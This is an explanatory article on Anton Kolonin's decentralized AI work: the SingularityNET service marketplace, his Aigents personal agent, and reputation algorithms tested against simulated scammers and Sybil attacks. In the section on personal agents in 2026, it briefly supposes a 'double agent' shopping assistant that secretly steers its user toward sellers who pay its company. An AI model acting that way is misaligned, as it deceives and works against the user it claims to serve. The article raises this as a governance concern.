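# Anton Kolonin on decentralized AI and the SingularityNET vision

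## Anton Kolonin and SingularityNET's marketplace for AI services

Anton Kolonin is a software architect and AI researcher in Novosibirsk, Russia. He founded Aigents, a project for personal software agents. Since 2017 he has also worked on SingularityNET, a project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that runs a marketplace where AI programs sell services to people and to one another. Much of his work addresses the risk that whoever owns the AI, the computing power or the money could end up governing everyone else.

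Kolonin's work combines three designs meant to prevent that outcome. In an open marketplace, anyone can offer an AI service, and no single company decides who takes part. A personal agent works for its own user, following online sources and analyzing the user's social connections. Reputation-based governance gives influence in a network to members whom other members have rated well. The marketplace is SingularityNET's shared project and predates Kolonin's writing on it. Aigents, the personal agent, is his own project, and he developed the reputation system largely with SingularityNET colleagues.

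### Who governs a network without an owner

Kolonin usually describes the problem in blockchain terms. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep together and nobody owns. A token is a tradable unit on such a record, which people use for payment and sometimes for voting. Since no owner certifies the record, the computers need a rule, called the consensus mechanism, for agreeing on whose version of it counts.

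Bitcoin relies on proof of work, which Aluko and Kolonin (2021) describe in *Proof-of-Reputation*. Computers compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions and collects a reward. Participants with more computing power win more often. In proof of stake, participants instead lock up funds for the right to add blocks, so wealthier participants have more influence.

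In *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018) point out that an alliance can capture a proof-of-work network by gathering a majority of its computing power, even briefly. They compare this to the "rule of power" in ancient societies, and proof of stake to modern capitalism, where extreme inequality lets one class take over the consensus. The historical parallels are loose, but the risk of takeover is a known weakness of both mechanisms. Kolonin's alternative is proof of reputation, which gives members influence in proportion to the reputation they have earned from others.

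Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the other term that recurs in his work. It means AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can, including ones it was not built for. In his 2020 talk *От узкого и слабого к сильному и общему* ("From narrow and weak to strong and general"), Kolonin adopted a definition from Goertzel, the AI researcher Pei Wang and others, which describes general intelligence as the ability to reach complex goals in different complex environments with limited resources and minimal risk. This definition does not require a single program or body, so a network could qualify.

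### From geophysics to SingularityNET

Kolonin came to AI from industrial software. According to a biography on the conference platform Underline, he learned programming in a special mathematics class in Akademgorodok, Novosibirsk's science district, and graduated from the Leningrad Mining Institute. He then wrote, on his own, a software package for processing geophysical data, which was put into production in many post-Soviet countries and formed the basis of his 1998 doctorate (listed by Math-Net.Ru, a Russian mathematics portal, under its Russian name, Candidate of technical sciences). He later worked on software that recognized text, music and moving objects, or detected events on financial markets.

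Kolonin has led Aigents since 2014. He joined SingularityNET in 2017 as an architect for AI and blockchain, and led work there on reputation systems and on unsupervised language learning, in which a program works out the structure of a language from unlabeled text. He brought the same subjects to Novosibirsk State University, where he became a lead specialist and lecturer. *Research topics 2017*, a list of student projects posted in November 2017 (Pavlovskiy, 2017), includes Kolonin's proposal for a mathematical study of the security of proof of reputation. The university's course *Application aspects of social data processing* draws heavily on his papers and covers social networks, reputation, language and the feasibility of AGI.

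As of March 2026, *Cognitive architecture and behavioral model based on social evidence and resource constraints* (Kolonin, 2026) lists his affiliations as Novosibirsk State University's Artificial Intelligence Research Center and the SingularityNET Foundation in Zug, Switzerland. His recent research has moved somewhat away from marketplaces. The university lists publications from 2023 to 2026 on automated trading, sentiment in Chinese text and the detection of distorted thinking in patients' narratives. However, one 2024 paper applies his reputation algorithm to Twitter posts about Bitcoin.

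### How an order moves through the marketplace

Goertzel and the robot designer David Hanson conceived SingularityNET and co-founded it with Simone Giacomelli. In 2017 the team was preparing a public token sale to pay for development. In *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences*, Goertzel told Bitcoin Magazine that the project would compete with Google and Facebook and needed a "war chest". The draft white paper he shared with the magazine described a network in which AI agents, programs that offer or buy services, exchange work and subcontract to each other.

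The first version was to run on Ethereum, a blockchain that supports smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met. These contracts let agents agree on the value of a piece of work and pay each other in tokens without a company in the middle (The Innovator, 2017).

In *Decentralized AI marketplace SingularityNET, Integrating social intelligence services Aigents* (2018), a talk at the OpenTalks.AI conference, Kolonin described the customer's side of the arrangement. The customer may contract with a single AI node, and that node may pass specialized parts of the task to others. The documentation that SingularityNET published with its early code fills in the machinery. Suppose a company in Lisbon has an hour-long video in Korean and wants a one-page summary in Portuguese:

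1. Providers have already advertised their services on the blockchain. They use a common catalog of definitions, so that two programs mean the same thing by "speech recognition".
2. The company finds an agent that summarizes videos and agrees to pay it, say, ten tokens.
3. This agent can condense text but cannot understand spoken Korean. It searches the network for a speech recognizer and a translator, and checks that both can do their parts.
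4. It negotiates terms with each. The result is a signed description of the service that neither side can alter afterwards, together with a job sheet that specifies the input, the output and the file formats.
5. The speech recognizer returns a Korean transcript, the translator turns it into Portuguese, and the summarizing agent writes the page.
6. The company pays its ten tokens. The summarizing agent pays three to the speech recognizer and two to the translator, and keeps five.

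The company deals with one supplier and need not know that the other two exist. In a similar example from SingularityNET, an agent that summarizes documents for corporate teams writes the text summary and assembles the final product itself, but may hire other agents to summarize video, recognize faces and pick out names and objects. A later edition of the white paper (SingularityNET, 2019) listed speech recognition and spoken-language detection among the services then in development, so the Korean video was roughly the kind of job the designers had in mind.

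A smart contract can ensure that the translator gets its two tokens when it delivers a file, but it cannot judge whether the translation is good. If the speech recognizer garbles the Korean, the customer sees only a bad summary and blames the summarizing agent. Existing agent markets have the same problem. *Anduin*, a November 2026 paper on reputation in such markets, observes that buyers face listings with arbitrary descriptions and cannot tell reliable providers from fraudulent ones. Buyers need some record of past performance, which is why Kolonin's work on marketplaces is closely tied to his work on reputation.

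### General intelligence from a network of agents

SingularityNET's founders wanted the marketplace to offer more than cheap summaries. In December 2017, Goertzel complained to Verdict AI, for *Hanson Robotics bringing AI development to the masses*, that AI consisted of separate modules for tasks such as playing Go, driving a car, and checking for credit card fraud, which he wanted to join. He told Bitcoin Magazine that AGI could emerge on the network from many people and programs, each with some degree of general intelligence.

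Kolonin approached the same idea by asking what intelligence is. Early in the 2018 talk, he asked whether it is a self-aware being that develops by interacting with its surroundings, like the thinking ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, or a pattern of cooperative behavior that evolves as many individuals work together. The rest of the talk, with its contracts, subcontracts and reputations, builds on the second possibility.

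His 2018 paper with Goertzel, Deborah Duong and Matt Iklé argues that a potentially viable route to AGI is through structures that emerge in a decentralized network of interacting agents. Such a network can go wrong in many ways, for instance if dishonest agents crowd out capable ones, so it needs a good reputation system. Any learning system also has to work out which of its parts deserve credit for a success, which AI researchers call the credit assignment problem. In the Korean example, the network improves only if the credit for a good summary reaches the agents whose work made it good. On this view, a reputation system has roughly the same role in the network as a training signal has in a single program.

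Kolonin and his co-authors accept that their approach is circular. A good reputation system needs good AI, because judging the quality of a translation, for example, takes intelligence, but the network needs a good reputation system to become more intelligent. They propose to start with a simple algorithm for common cases and use the network's growing intelligence to help with harder ones. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it does not establish that the process would lead to general intelligence rather than to an efficient market for narrow services. The paper's trials do not test this, since they compute reputations for users of existing social networks and blockchains. Goertzel conceded in 2017 that the platform would not remove the need for basic work on reasoning, learning and memory.

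The case for a market among AI programs was strongest when every program was narrow, and it has also weakened with time. A single large language model can now both translate and summarize a transcript, so a summarizing agent has less reason to buy translation from another. Specialized data, private tools and spare computing power may still be worth buying, but that is a smaller role for the market than the one Goertzel described in 2017.

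A slide in Kolonin's 2018 talk presents SingularityNET as a "Social Network and Marketplace for Robots Audit-able by Humans". The social network part follows from his view of reputation, since agents that rate and hire each other form a web of relationships much as people do online. Aluko and Kolonin later made auditing a principle of their design, with every member able to see and check all reputation values. A person could then trace a given translator's reputation back through the ratings behind it. Open ratings would show who trusted whom, but not how the translator arrived at its translation, and someone would still have to do the checking in a market where programs trade far faster than people read.

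*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a later paper on overseeing many interacting agents, calls for agent markets with reputation systems that resist manipulation, including by one party that controls many false identities. It would also require each agent to have a permanent identifier in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity, before entering the market. SingularityNET's model is looser. According to its partner project NuNet, anyone with SingularityNET's development kit can create an agent and put it online. Easy entry serves Kolonin's aim of preventing a few parties from controlling AI, but it also makes it harder to find the person responsible when an agent cheats.

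### What SingularityNET built and how much use it gets

The early code's demonstration ran only three nodes, Alice, Bob and Charlie, and the developers had tested it on just one version of one operating system. By the 2018 talk, an adapter also connected Aigents to the network as a service. The team planned to fully deploy the platform in 2018, and a working marketplace followed.

SingularityNET's marketplace was less decentralized in practice than in design. The SingularityNET Foundation was to oversee the network at first, with a self-governing cooperative as the eventual goal. According to *SingularityNET*, an undated community guide from Built on Cardano, the official registry of services was on Ethereum, but the marketplace used a centralized copy because querying the blockchain was slow and expensive. Such costs may also explain the project's interest in other blockchains. At the end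 of 2020, it announced a collaboration with the company behind Cardano, a rival to Ethereum. IOG's *Decentralizing social media* later reported that the project planned to move to Cardano.

There is little evidence of demand for the marketplace. In an interview from around 2023, The Cryptonomist told SingularityNET's chief operating officer, Janet Adams, that the marketplace "seems not so busy". Adams replied that it could democratize access to AI, but did not say how many customers or jobs it had. She did say that transactions on a bridge that moves tokens between Ethereum and Cardano rose by 68 percent from 2022 to 2023, and the volume of transfers by 50 percent. She gave no starting figures, and these percentages measure the movement of tokens, which people may hold or trade without buying an AI service.

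The most recent large release came in November 2025, when SingularityNET and its partners in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, including Fetch.ai and CUDOS, released two products (IT Brief Australia, *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*, 2025). Hyperon, released in an early "alpha" version, is a framework for building AI systems that combine neural networks with logic and evolutionary learning. ASI:Chain is a blockchain intended for billions of autonomous agents, with a log of who made each change, when and why. It opened as a development network where programmers could create accounts and move test assets, with wider public testing still to come.

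Goertzel described the aims of the release in an undated interview, DL Research's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*. Agents on the new system would share their intermediate reasoning as well as finished results, which is closer to a common mind than the 2018 marketplace, where they exchanged jobs and files. He expected early traction but gave no usage figures. The development network relies partly on delegated proof of stake, in which token holders elect the members who run the record, and Goertzel counted this among its democratic mechanisms. Kolonin's 2018 paper, which Goertzel co-signed, had dismissed the same mechanism as leaving the system "manually controlled".

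There seem to be no public figures for any year on the marketplace's paying customers, completed jobs or revenue. Meanwhile, software agents now trade with each other elsewhere. *Anduin* identifies x402, where agents pay for online services on a blockchain, as the largest marketplace of this kind, and draws on a continuous 157-day record of its settled payments.

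## Aigents and the idea of a personal AI agent

While the marketplace opens up the sale of AI services, Kolonin's personal agent is meant to give individual users their own AI, which learns what they care about. The idea is older than Aigents. Whitt (2025) recounts in *Rise of the Knowmebots* that the internet pioneers Bob Kahn and Vint Cerf proposed "Knowbots" in 1988, programs that would move between databases to answer a user's queries and guard the user's sensitive content.

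### From web watcher to "magic mirror"

Kolonin's *Intelligent agent for web watching*, submitted to a Russian journal in April 2015, describes the early design. The user, whom the paper calls the agent's "human master", lists websites and topics, and can add text patterns to look for under each topic. In Kolonin's example, a user who wants news of storms defines a pattern made up of the word "storm", a verb such as "approaching" and a region such as Southwest Siberia, in that order. The agent repeatedly downloads the pages, looks for matches, and sends the user any new ones by chat or email, with the time and source.

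The user then answers "yes" to confirm a report or "no" to lower the weight of the evidence for it, and can also mark an item as relevant but already known. The agent is supposed to use these replies to work out its own patterns, which gradually replace the user's if they find more relevant and more novel items.

All of this takes place in Agent Language, a simplified English in which "My things temperature, storm" adds two topics to the user's list. Kolonin chose it because he expected that understanding ordinary human language would take much more research, and more computing power than consumer devices had. That was a sensible choice in 2015, though it meant users had to learn the simplified language.

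The paper left testing for later. In the same year, *Aigents* (Kolonin, 2015) reported on an implementation of "adaptive personal software agents". The software stayed close to the first design. Aigents version 2.1.9, which carries Kolonin's 2020 copyright notice, has almost the same sign-up dialogue as the web-watching paper, including the example user John and his email address.

Next, in a post from around 2017, Aigents presented an application that combined the user's input with their social network history. It worked with Facebook, Google+ and the Russian network VKontakte, and later with Steemit, a social network that runs on a blockchain. According to Aigents' *How to get your personal analytics for Steemit social network*, people registered on aigents.com and told the bot their Steemit name to get a report.

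By March 2018, Kolonin was describing Aigents as a "magic mirror" that recognizes users' preferences, lets them know their friends and finds what they need. His slides placed it among the "end-user AI tools" in SingularityNET's ecosystem. Two years later, he called it a "Personal Internet Assistant" and described it in terms of the definition of general intelligence he had adopted. Its goal was to reach information online, its limited resources were processor time and memory, and its main risk was that websites would ban it.

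Kolonin, under the username Akolonin, also announced support for the forum software Discourse in *Personal Social Analytics and Reputation Graphs for Discourse Forums*. Forum members could get profiles, activity reports and reputation scores.

### How Aigents measures a friendship

The mirror is a graph with the user in the middle. Aigents' *Social Graph as Mirror in the Net* explains how to read it. "Authorities", who receive many likes and comments from the user and return few, are at the top. Friends and colleagues, with whom the exchange is roughly even, appear level with the user. Followers are lower, and "fans", whose attention the user barely returns, are at the bottom. Wider arrows mean more frequent contact. A larger halo around a person means their interests are closer to the user's, which Aigents judged from the words each person used.

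Kolonin's 2018 slides give the formulas behind several such scores. To find "best friends", Aigents multiplies the likes a user gives a contact by the likes and comments that come back. It then divides by the highest such product among the user's contacts:

B = L(out) × (L(in) + C(in)) ÷ highest product

Here L(out) is the number of likes given, and L(in) and C(in) are the likes and comments received. Suppose a user has three contacts, with these invented numbers:

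| Contact | Likes given | Likes + comments received | Product | "Best friends" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 60 | 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 |
| Boris | 5 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 80 | 80 ÷ 80 = 1.00 |
| Vera | 20 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 20 | 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 |

Vera gets the most likes but comes last because she hardly responds. She comes first on the "authorities" score, which divides the likes and comments a user gives someone by one plus the number received in return. If the user has written no comments, Vera's score before scaling is 20 ÷ 2 = 10, compared with about 1.4 for Anna and 0.3 for Boris.

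The "best friends" formula ignores the user's own comments, so a contact whose posts the user discusses every day but never likes scores zero. If there is any exchange, at least one contact scores 1, even if that contact and the user have only swapped a single like. The score ranks contacts against each other but is a poor measure of how close any of them is to the user.

The data were a bigger problem than the formula. On Facebook and Google+, Aigents could see only activity on the user's own page, so a close friend from a discussion group might look like a stranger. In a 2018 Russian paper written with Goertzel and others, Kolonin reported considerable reliability for a small circle of consenting users who communicated intensively enough, but less when people mostly talked in groups or on other people's pages. The paper gives no figures for either network, for confidentiality reasons. It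 also reports that Facebook had by then closed almost all official access to user data for outside developers, making such research practically impossible outside Facebook.

### What it means for a user to own an agent

These texts, in English and Russian, call the agent personal and the user its master, but they do not claim that the user owns it. Ownership could mean holding the data, running the software, being able to change the code, or being the person whose interests the agent serves, and a user can have some of these without the others. Which ones a user has depends on how they get Aigents. The 2018 Russian paper lists two routes, the website and the open-source code.

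| | Website (aigents.com) | Own copy of the open-source code |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the agent's data | Aigents, on its server | The user |
| Who runs the software | Aigents | The user |
| Who can change the code | Aigents, for the version on the site | The user, for that copy |
| Whose interests it serves | The user's by design, but the user has to trust the operator | The user's by design, and the user can inspect the code |

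The 2015 design requires the agent to isolate each user's private data from everyone else's, so that one user's changes affect only the agent's picture of that user. This protects users from one another but not from whoever runs the server, who still holds all the accounts.

The second route gives a user much more control, but it takes some skill. According to Aigents' instructions, the user needs Java, a few separately downloaded libraries, and a build script. A single command then starts the desktop program, and the same code can run as a server, but changing the program requires programming skills. Novosibirsk State University tells students on its social computing course that they can reuse some of the code in their own projects. These students are probably closer to the typical owner of a private copy than the Facebook users the mirror was meant for.

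Even a private copy of the agent depends on data from other companies. The user may hold the agent's records, but the agent makes them from likes and comments that Facebook still holds. When Facebook cut off access, people with their own copy lost the view of their friendships, as did everyone using the website.

Kolonin gives a mostly technical answer to the question of whose interests the agent serves. The user sets the topics and trains the agent through feedback. This works reasonably well for a news filter, where the user can see a bad result and reject it. It works less well for the hosted service as a whole, because a user cannot tell from the news it delivers what else the operator does with the data.

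### The corporate version and the charge of spying

In *Smart Society with Aigents*, an undated post seeking business partners, Aigents offered a third arrangement, in which a company could rent or license the software and install it on its own infrastructure. The company would then hold the data and run the program, and many of the people in the data would be its employees.

The post listed the milder functions, such as finding colleagues with similar interests, as already available. Within half a year, Aigents planned to identify "implicit governance and subordination structures", meaning who really defers to whom. Within a year, it planned to rank threats from outsiders, such as fraud, and threats from the users themselves. The latter included insulting friends and colleagues under temporary stress, and breaking the law or the community's ethical standards. The plan also covered psychological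 models of users and, later, corporate email.

A reader asked whether the corporate version involved spying on staff. The project replied that this did not seem to be spying as long as people had knowingly published the information for public use, and employees had signed agreements to share their business communications with the company. It added that the company would have to follow data protection law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), "like it or not".

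The reply rules out secret monitoring but is less convincing on consent. An employee who must sign to keep a job has little real choice, and a customer who writes to that employee has not signed anything. When employees sign a form that covers business email, that is also quite different from agreeing to let software predict when they will insult a colleague.

Public posts raise a similar difficulty. On Steemit, a user of the mirror could click on anyone in the graph and see the network from that person's position. Aigents also published an analysis of three named Steemit accounts, including the words that one author's fans liked most. All of this came from public records, but people who post in public may not expect a stranger to assemble their posts into a profile. Users' ownership of the tool does not protect the other people whose information it shows.

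### Personal agents in 2026

Personal agents were a niche idea when Kolonin began, but large companies now build their own. *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain Climate Backlash* (IBTimes UK, September 2026) reported that the head of Meta wants to give billions of people access to personal "superintelligence", amid growing concern over privacy and corporate control. In *From the Internet of social networks to the Internet of personal AI*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026) study such agents as new intermediaries between people and the web, and identify the concentration of power as one of the issues.

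These agents can do far more than Aigents, which mostly matched patterns and counted likes. Whitt argues that an agent needs both capability and a relationship in which it represents the person it acts for. Without legal duties of care and loyalty, he warns, a personal agent may become a "double agent" that supposedly works for its user but secretly works for someone else. For example, a company's shopping assistant might steer its user toward sellers who pay the company. The user would see only a plausible recommendation, and giving yes-or-no feedback would not reveal the better offer the assistant had left out.

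Private copies have also become more practical. OpenJarvis, an open-source framework from two Stanford laboratories, runs language models on the user's own machine. In the example on its website, it answers a question about the user's calendar without sending anything to an outside server. Ollama's *OpenJarvis* (2026) announced version 1.0 in May and noted that most personal AI still sends every request to the cloud. Ollama makes software for running models locally, so it has an interest in the comparison. But it also observes that local models can already handle most everyday conversation and reasoning. This removes Kolonin's main reason for a special language, since people can now speak normally to an agent on their own computer.

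If users owned their agents in this fuller sense, the supplier could no longer read their requests, change the agent's behavior overnight or withdraw it. Users could also switch models without handing their history to a new company. But they would have to handle security and updates themselves. Reading the open code would also not show them whether a language model favors a particular seller, because that depends on billions of numerical settings produced by training. Aigents' hand-written patterns were much easier to check.

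User ownership would also not solve the Facebook problem, since a platform can refuse to deal with an agent it does not control. Whitt proposes giving personal agents a standard way to connect to large institutions' AI systems, query them and contest their decisions. He considers both voluntary adoption by companies and legislation. Companies that sell their own personal agents have a reason not to adopt the standard, so a legal requirement seems more dependable.

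## Reputation as a basis for governance: the algorithm and its tests

Neither an open marketplace nor a personal agent determines who makes decisions for the network as a whole. Kolonin wants influence to depend on reputation. In *Generalized Reputation Computation Ontology and Temporal Graph Architecture*, Kolonin (2019) argued that no society has yet found a reliable way to reach lasting democratic consensus, and that a well-equipped or wealthy minority can easily take over existing blockchains too.

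| Mechanism | What gives a member influence | How a minority could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Computing power | Gather most of the computing power, even briefly |
| Proof of stake | Funds locked up | Gather enough funds |
| Proof of reputation | Good ratings from reputable members | Win, buy or fake such ratings |

The third mechanism goes back to a 2017 Aigents post, *Proof of Reputation as Liquid Democracy for Blockchain*. The mechanism adds up the ratings a member receives, weighting each by the rater's own reputation. In liquid democracy, people may vote directly or pass their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on. A good rating has a similar effect because it passes some of the rater's standing to the person rated. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in much the same way, giving more weight to links from well-linked pages.

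According to the post, this should defeat large numbers of false accounts. Even if a thousand of them praise an attacker, their ratings add little because no reputable member has praised them. The post also suggested subtracting mutual ratings, so that two members who keep praising each other gain nothing. That would not catch false accounts that give praise without receiving it in return.

### How weighted liquid rank works

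In 2018, Kolonin and colleagues developed the idea into an algorithm called weighted liquid rank, which also takes account of the money involved. *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation* (2026) is a recent attempt to build on it. In its simplified form, the formula is a weighted average:

new score = sum of (rating × payment × rater's reputation) ÷ sum of (payment × rater's reputation)

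Suppose a seller cheats a buyer whose reputation is 0.9. The buyer paid 100 and rates the seller 0. The seller has three false accounts, each with a reputation of 0.1. Each account pays 100 and rates the seller 1.

| Rater | Payment × reputation | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest buyer | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Three false accounts | 3 × (100 × 0.1) = 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | | 30 |

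The seller's score is 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25, whereas a plain average of the four ratings would be 0.75. But the false accounts can still raise the score by paying more. If they pay 1,000 each, it rises to 300 ÷ 390, or 0.77.

The protection also depends on false accounts having low reputations. Every new account needs a starting score, which Kolonin's tests on Steemit set at 0.5. Three false accounts with that reputation would lift the seller to 0.63 without paying any more than the honest buyer. Using more accounts would also help the seller, since nine at 0.1 would together carry as much weight as the honest buyer.

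The program then scales the result against the largest change in the network and blends it with the member's old score. The 2018 formula weights each part of a member's history by its length, so after nine months, a tenth month makes up a tenth of the score. Old ratings lose weight as the history grows but still count, although the paper allows for faster fading. A 2019 version gives the old score a fixed share. If that share is one half and the seller's old score was 0.8, the new score is 0.525 before any further scaling. One period later, the original 0.8 has a weight of one quarter.

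The 2019 version also replaced the average with a sum, so a zero rating no longer lowers a seller's score. The honest buyer's zero adds nothing, and the cheating seller keeps the 30 points from the false accounts. High sales can also make up for poor service. A seller rated 0.25 on sales of 1,000 collects more points than one rated 1 on sales of 100, if their buyers are equally reputable. An optional setting turns bad ratings into negative ones, which would give the cheating seller 30 − 90 = −60 points.

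### First trials on Steemit and Ethereum

When Kolonin and his colleagues tried the algorithm on real networks in 2018, a few members got very high scores and nearly everyone else got about zero. Kolonin's Russian paper of that year described the result on Ethereum, where payments were the only available ratings, as "winner takes all". This is a serious problem for a system in which reputation confers power, because a few highly rated members would rule instead of the rich.

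To address this, the researchers used logarithms, which compress large differences. Suppose three members have raw scores of 9, 99 and 999. Dividing by the highest gives about 0.01, 0.10 and 1. Adding one and taking base-10 logarithms first turns the raw scores into 1, 2 and 3, and dividing by the highest then gives 0.33, 0.67 and 1. On Ethereum, the researchers also took logarithms of the payments. The resulting scores looked plausible but were still very uneven.

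The Russian paper compared the Ethereum scores with public lists of suspected scam addresses and presumably trustworthy ones. It reported a consistently positive correlation but gave no number for it, and called the results very preliminary.

The first Steemit trial treated every comment as praise, so even an angry reply would have raised its target's reputation. Kolonin's later test used votes, comments and payments from the whole network. He picked five accounts at random from blacklists kept by administrators and volunteers, and five from lists of well-known users called "whales". All ten started with a reputation of 0.5. Over three months, the blacklisted accounts lost reputation quickly, while the whales lost it slowly or not at all.

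That is the expected pattern, but ten accounts are too few to show how often the algorithm would mistake an honest user for a scammer. The choice of whales is also a problem because famous users attract many votes and comments, so the test may have detected fame rather than honesty. A harder test would have compared blacklisted accounts with honest users who had equally small followings.

### Scammers in a simulated market

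Simulations allowed larger tests because the researchers knew which participants were dishonest. In *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (2019), Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues modeled up to 1,000 agents trading for six months. They used nine buyers per seller, a ratio based on data from 16 real marketplaces.

One agent in five was dishonest. Dishonest buyers gave top ratings to dishonest sellers and traded ten times as often as honest agents, but paid less per trade. Honest buyers rated a dishonest seller zero and never bought from it again. When the reputation system was on, honest buyers bought only from sellers who scored at least 0.4.

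Ratings that ignored payments made no difference. Honest buyers lost 1.1 percent of their spending to scams with or without them. Weighting ratings by payment did help, but how much depended on the price of the fake purchases:

| Average honest payment compared with a fake one | Honest buyers' losses, no system | Losses, payment-weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as large | 1.1% | 0.1% |
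| 20 times as large | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 times as large | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The system worked very well against scammers who spent little on deception. The researchers concluded that markets where the volume of fake trade approaches that of honest trade might be safer without a shared reputation system.

Applying logarithms to payments, as on Ethereum, raised losses back to 1.1 percent even in the most favorable market, probably because it shrank the gap between honest and fake payments that had exposed the scammers. The researchers therefore advised against using logarithms on payments in marketplaces, so their remedy for lopsided scores does not work in every setting.

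They also found a conflict between "security", meaning protection from scams, and "equity", meaning a fair score for honest sellers. *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (2019) used the same two goals. Outside the healthiest markets, stricter settings misclassified more honest sellers. Steering buyers away from scammers also made the scores less accurate, because only buyers who had lost money to scammers could report them.

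These scammers were fairly easy to spot, since they traded more often and paid less than everyone else. *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2022) removed this clue by giving honest and dishonest participants the same trading patterns. Its main results come from a market of 1,000 participants over half a year. About 900 were buyers and 100 were sellers, and 5 percent of each group were dishonest. The scammers replaced their identities every 10, 30, 92 or 182 days.

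Buyers in this market sold nothing, so nobody rated them, and they had no reputation with which to weight their ratings. The researchers tried two substitutes, how long a buyer had been on the market and how much the buyer had spent there. Both came on top of the weighting by payment. The table shows the share of honest buyers' spending that went to scammers:

| Scammers' identities last | No system | Unweighted ratings | Weighted by payment | Also by time on the market | Also by total spending |
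|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4.4% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 3.9% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 92 days | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 182 days | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

Unweighted ratings increased losses throughout, presumably because false praise steered honest buyers toward scammers. Weighting by time almost eliminated losses to short-lived identities. A false buyer who disappears after ten days builds up little weight compared with someone who has been buying for months.

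Patient scammers did much better. The researchers also measured what scammers took from honest buyers as a percentage of what they spent on fake purchases. When scammers kept each identity for 182 days, this ratio fell from 44 percent without a reputation system to 30 percent under time weighting, but only to 40 percent under spending weighting. However, patience also reduced scammers' returns. Without a reputation system, they did best by changing identity every ten days, which gave a ratio of 81 percent. Under time weighting, the best of the four schedules was 92 days, which gave 36 percent. The system therefore cut the ratio by more than half even when scammers chose their best schedule.

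Both substitutes have drawbacks. Weighting by time gives new buyers little say, however careful their judgments are, and a new seller has to win over established customers. The 2019 marketplace paper recognized this danger and included openness to honest newcomers in its definition of equity. *Application of Liquid Rank Reputation System for Content Recommendation* (2022) suggests starting from the people a user already follows, so that good but little-known creators in that circle can be recommended, though this would not help someone without contacts.

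Weighting opinions by spending gives rich buyers more influence than poor ones, which is Kolonin's objection to proof of stake. It is also easier to cheat than the simulation suggests. The 2022 paper likens this spending to burning money, but when the same person controls the false buyer and the false seller, that person keeps the payment. The researchers acknowledged that scammers might not have to spend the full price to obtain a fake rating, and asked readers to use the profit figures only to compare systems.

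The simulations support using payment and time as evidence of honesty. They provide much less evidence about the idea behind liquid rank, that ratings from reputable members should count for more, because the buyers in the 2022 market had no reputations of their own. The simulations also measured losses on purchases, and a system that protects buyers might still fail against people trying to take over a network's decisions.

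### Running a blockchain on reputation

Using reputation for governance also requires someone to calculate the scores. One option in the 2018 paper is to have several trusted agencies each calculate them and submit their results. If enough of the results match, the network accepts them. If the agencies cannot agree in time, the scores stay frozen and administrators have to investigate, so the network still depends on a small trusted group.

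Aluko and Kolonin tried to avoid this in 2021 by having the most reputable members calculate the scores while they maintain the blockchain:

1. The members with the highest scores form a group that together holds more than half of the network's reputation.
2. A random draw selects one of them as leader. The leader assembles the next block of transactions and calculates everyone's new score.
3. The others check the work and vote, with weights equal to their reputations from the previous round.
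4. The block passes if members holding more than two-thirds of the group's reputation approve it. The new scores go on a second, linked chain that everyone can read.

Two-thirds of a little over half is about a third, so members with just over a third of all reputation can decide for the whole network. If scores are as uneven as in the first Ethereum trial, those members might be a handful of accounts. Who governs therefore depends heavily on how evenly the algorithm spreads reputation.

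The prototype, with up to 1,000 nodes, handled as many as 1,100 transactions per second, compared with listed figures of 7 for proof of work and 60 for proof of stake. Aluko and Kolonin argued that the design was secure but did not simulate attacks. In a group of 15, for example, a malicious member has a one-in-15 chance of becoming leader and cannot reach two-thirds of the vote alone. They conceded that the network is most vulnerable at the start, when all members have the same score and the honest cannot be told from the malicious. An attacker could also behave well for months before attacking the network, as the patient scammers did in the simulated market.

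### False identities and real payments

Sybil attacks, in which one party controls many false identities, threaten any system that counts opinions from strangers. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that a reputation system can have at most two of three properties: handling every kind of contribution, needing no trusted party, and fully resisting Sybil attacks. Kolonin wants a general system without a central authority. If the conjecture is right, he has to accept that some Sybil attacks will succeed and try to limit what the attackers gain.

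PageRank, on which weighted liquid rank builds, does not limit how much reputation an attacker can gain by adding links among its own accounts. MeritRank calculates reputation outward from trusted starting points, lets it weaken with distance, and penalizes accounts that connect to everyone else through a single member. Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks with up to 50 false identities, using data on 2,057 participants from the forum of MakerDAO, an online organization. These measures sharply limited the attacker's gains.

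Fading old feedback had the opposite effect, because recent ratings then counted for more and the attacker could supply fresh ones from new identities every week. This is awkward for Kolonin because fading old ratings is one of his basic principles. Giving less weight to raters who are new to the market may partly offset the problem.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found evidence of cheating in ERC-8004, a system of open registries that holds public reputation records for AI agents, on three blockchains. After the researchers removed feedback that appeared to come from Sybil accounts, 15.8 percent of rated agents on Ethereum had no valid feedback left, compared with 77.9 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 percent on Base. Few ratings came from verifiable transactions, which supports Kolonin's decision to tie ratings to payments.

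*Anduin* shows, however, that payments alone are not enough. In the worked example above, the false accounts pay a seller who is working with them, so the 3,000 comes back. At the study's average fee of about 1.7 cents per payment, raising the score to 0.77 would cost roughly five cents.

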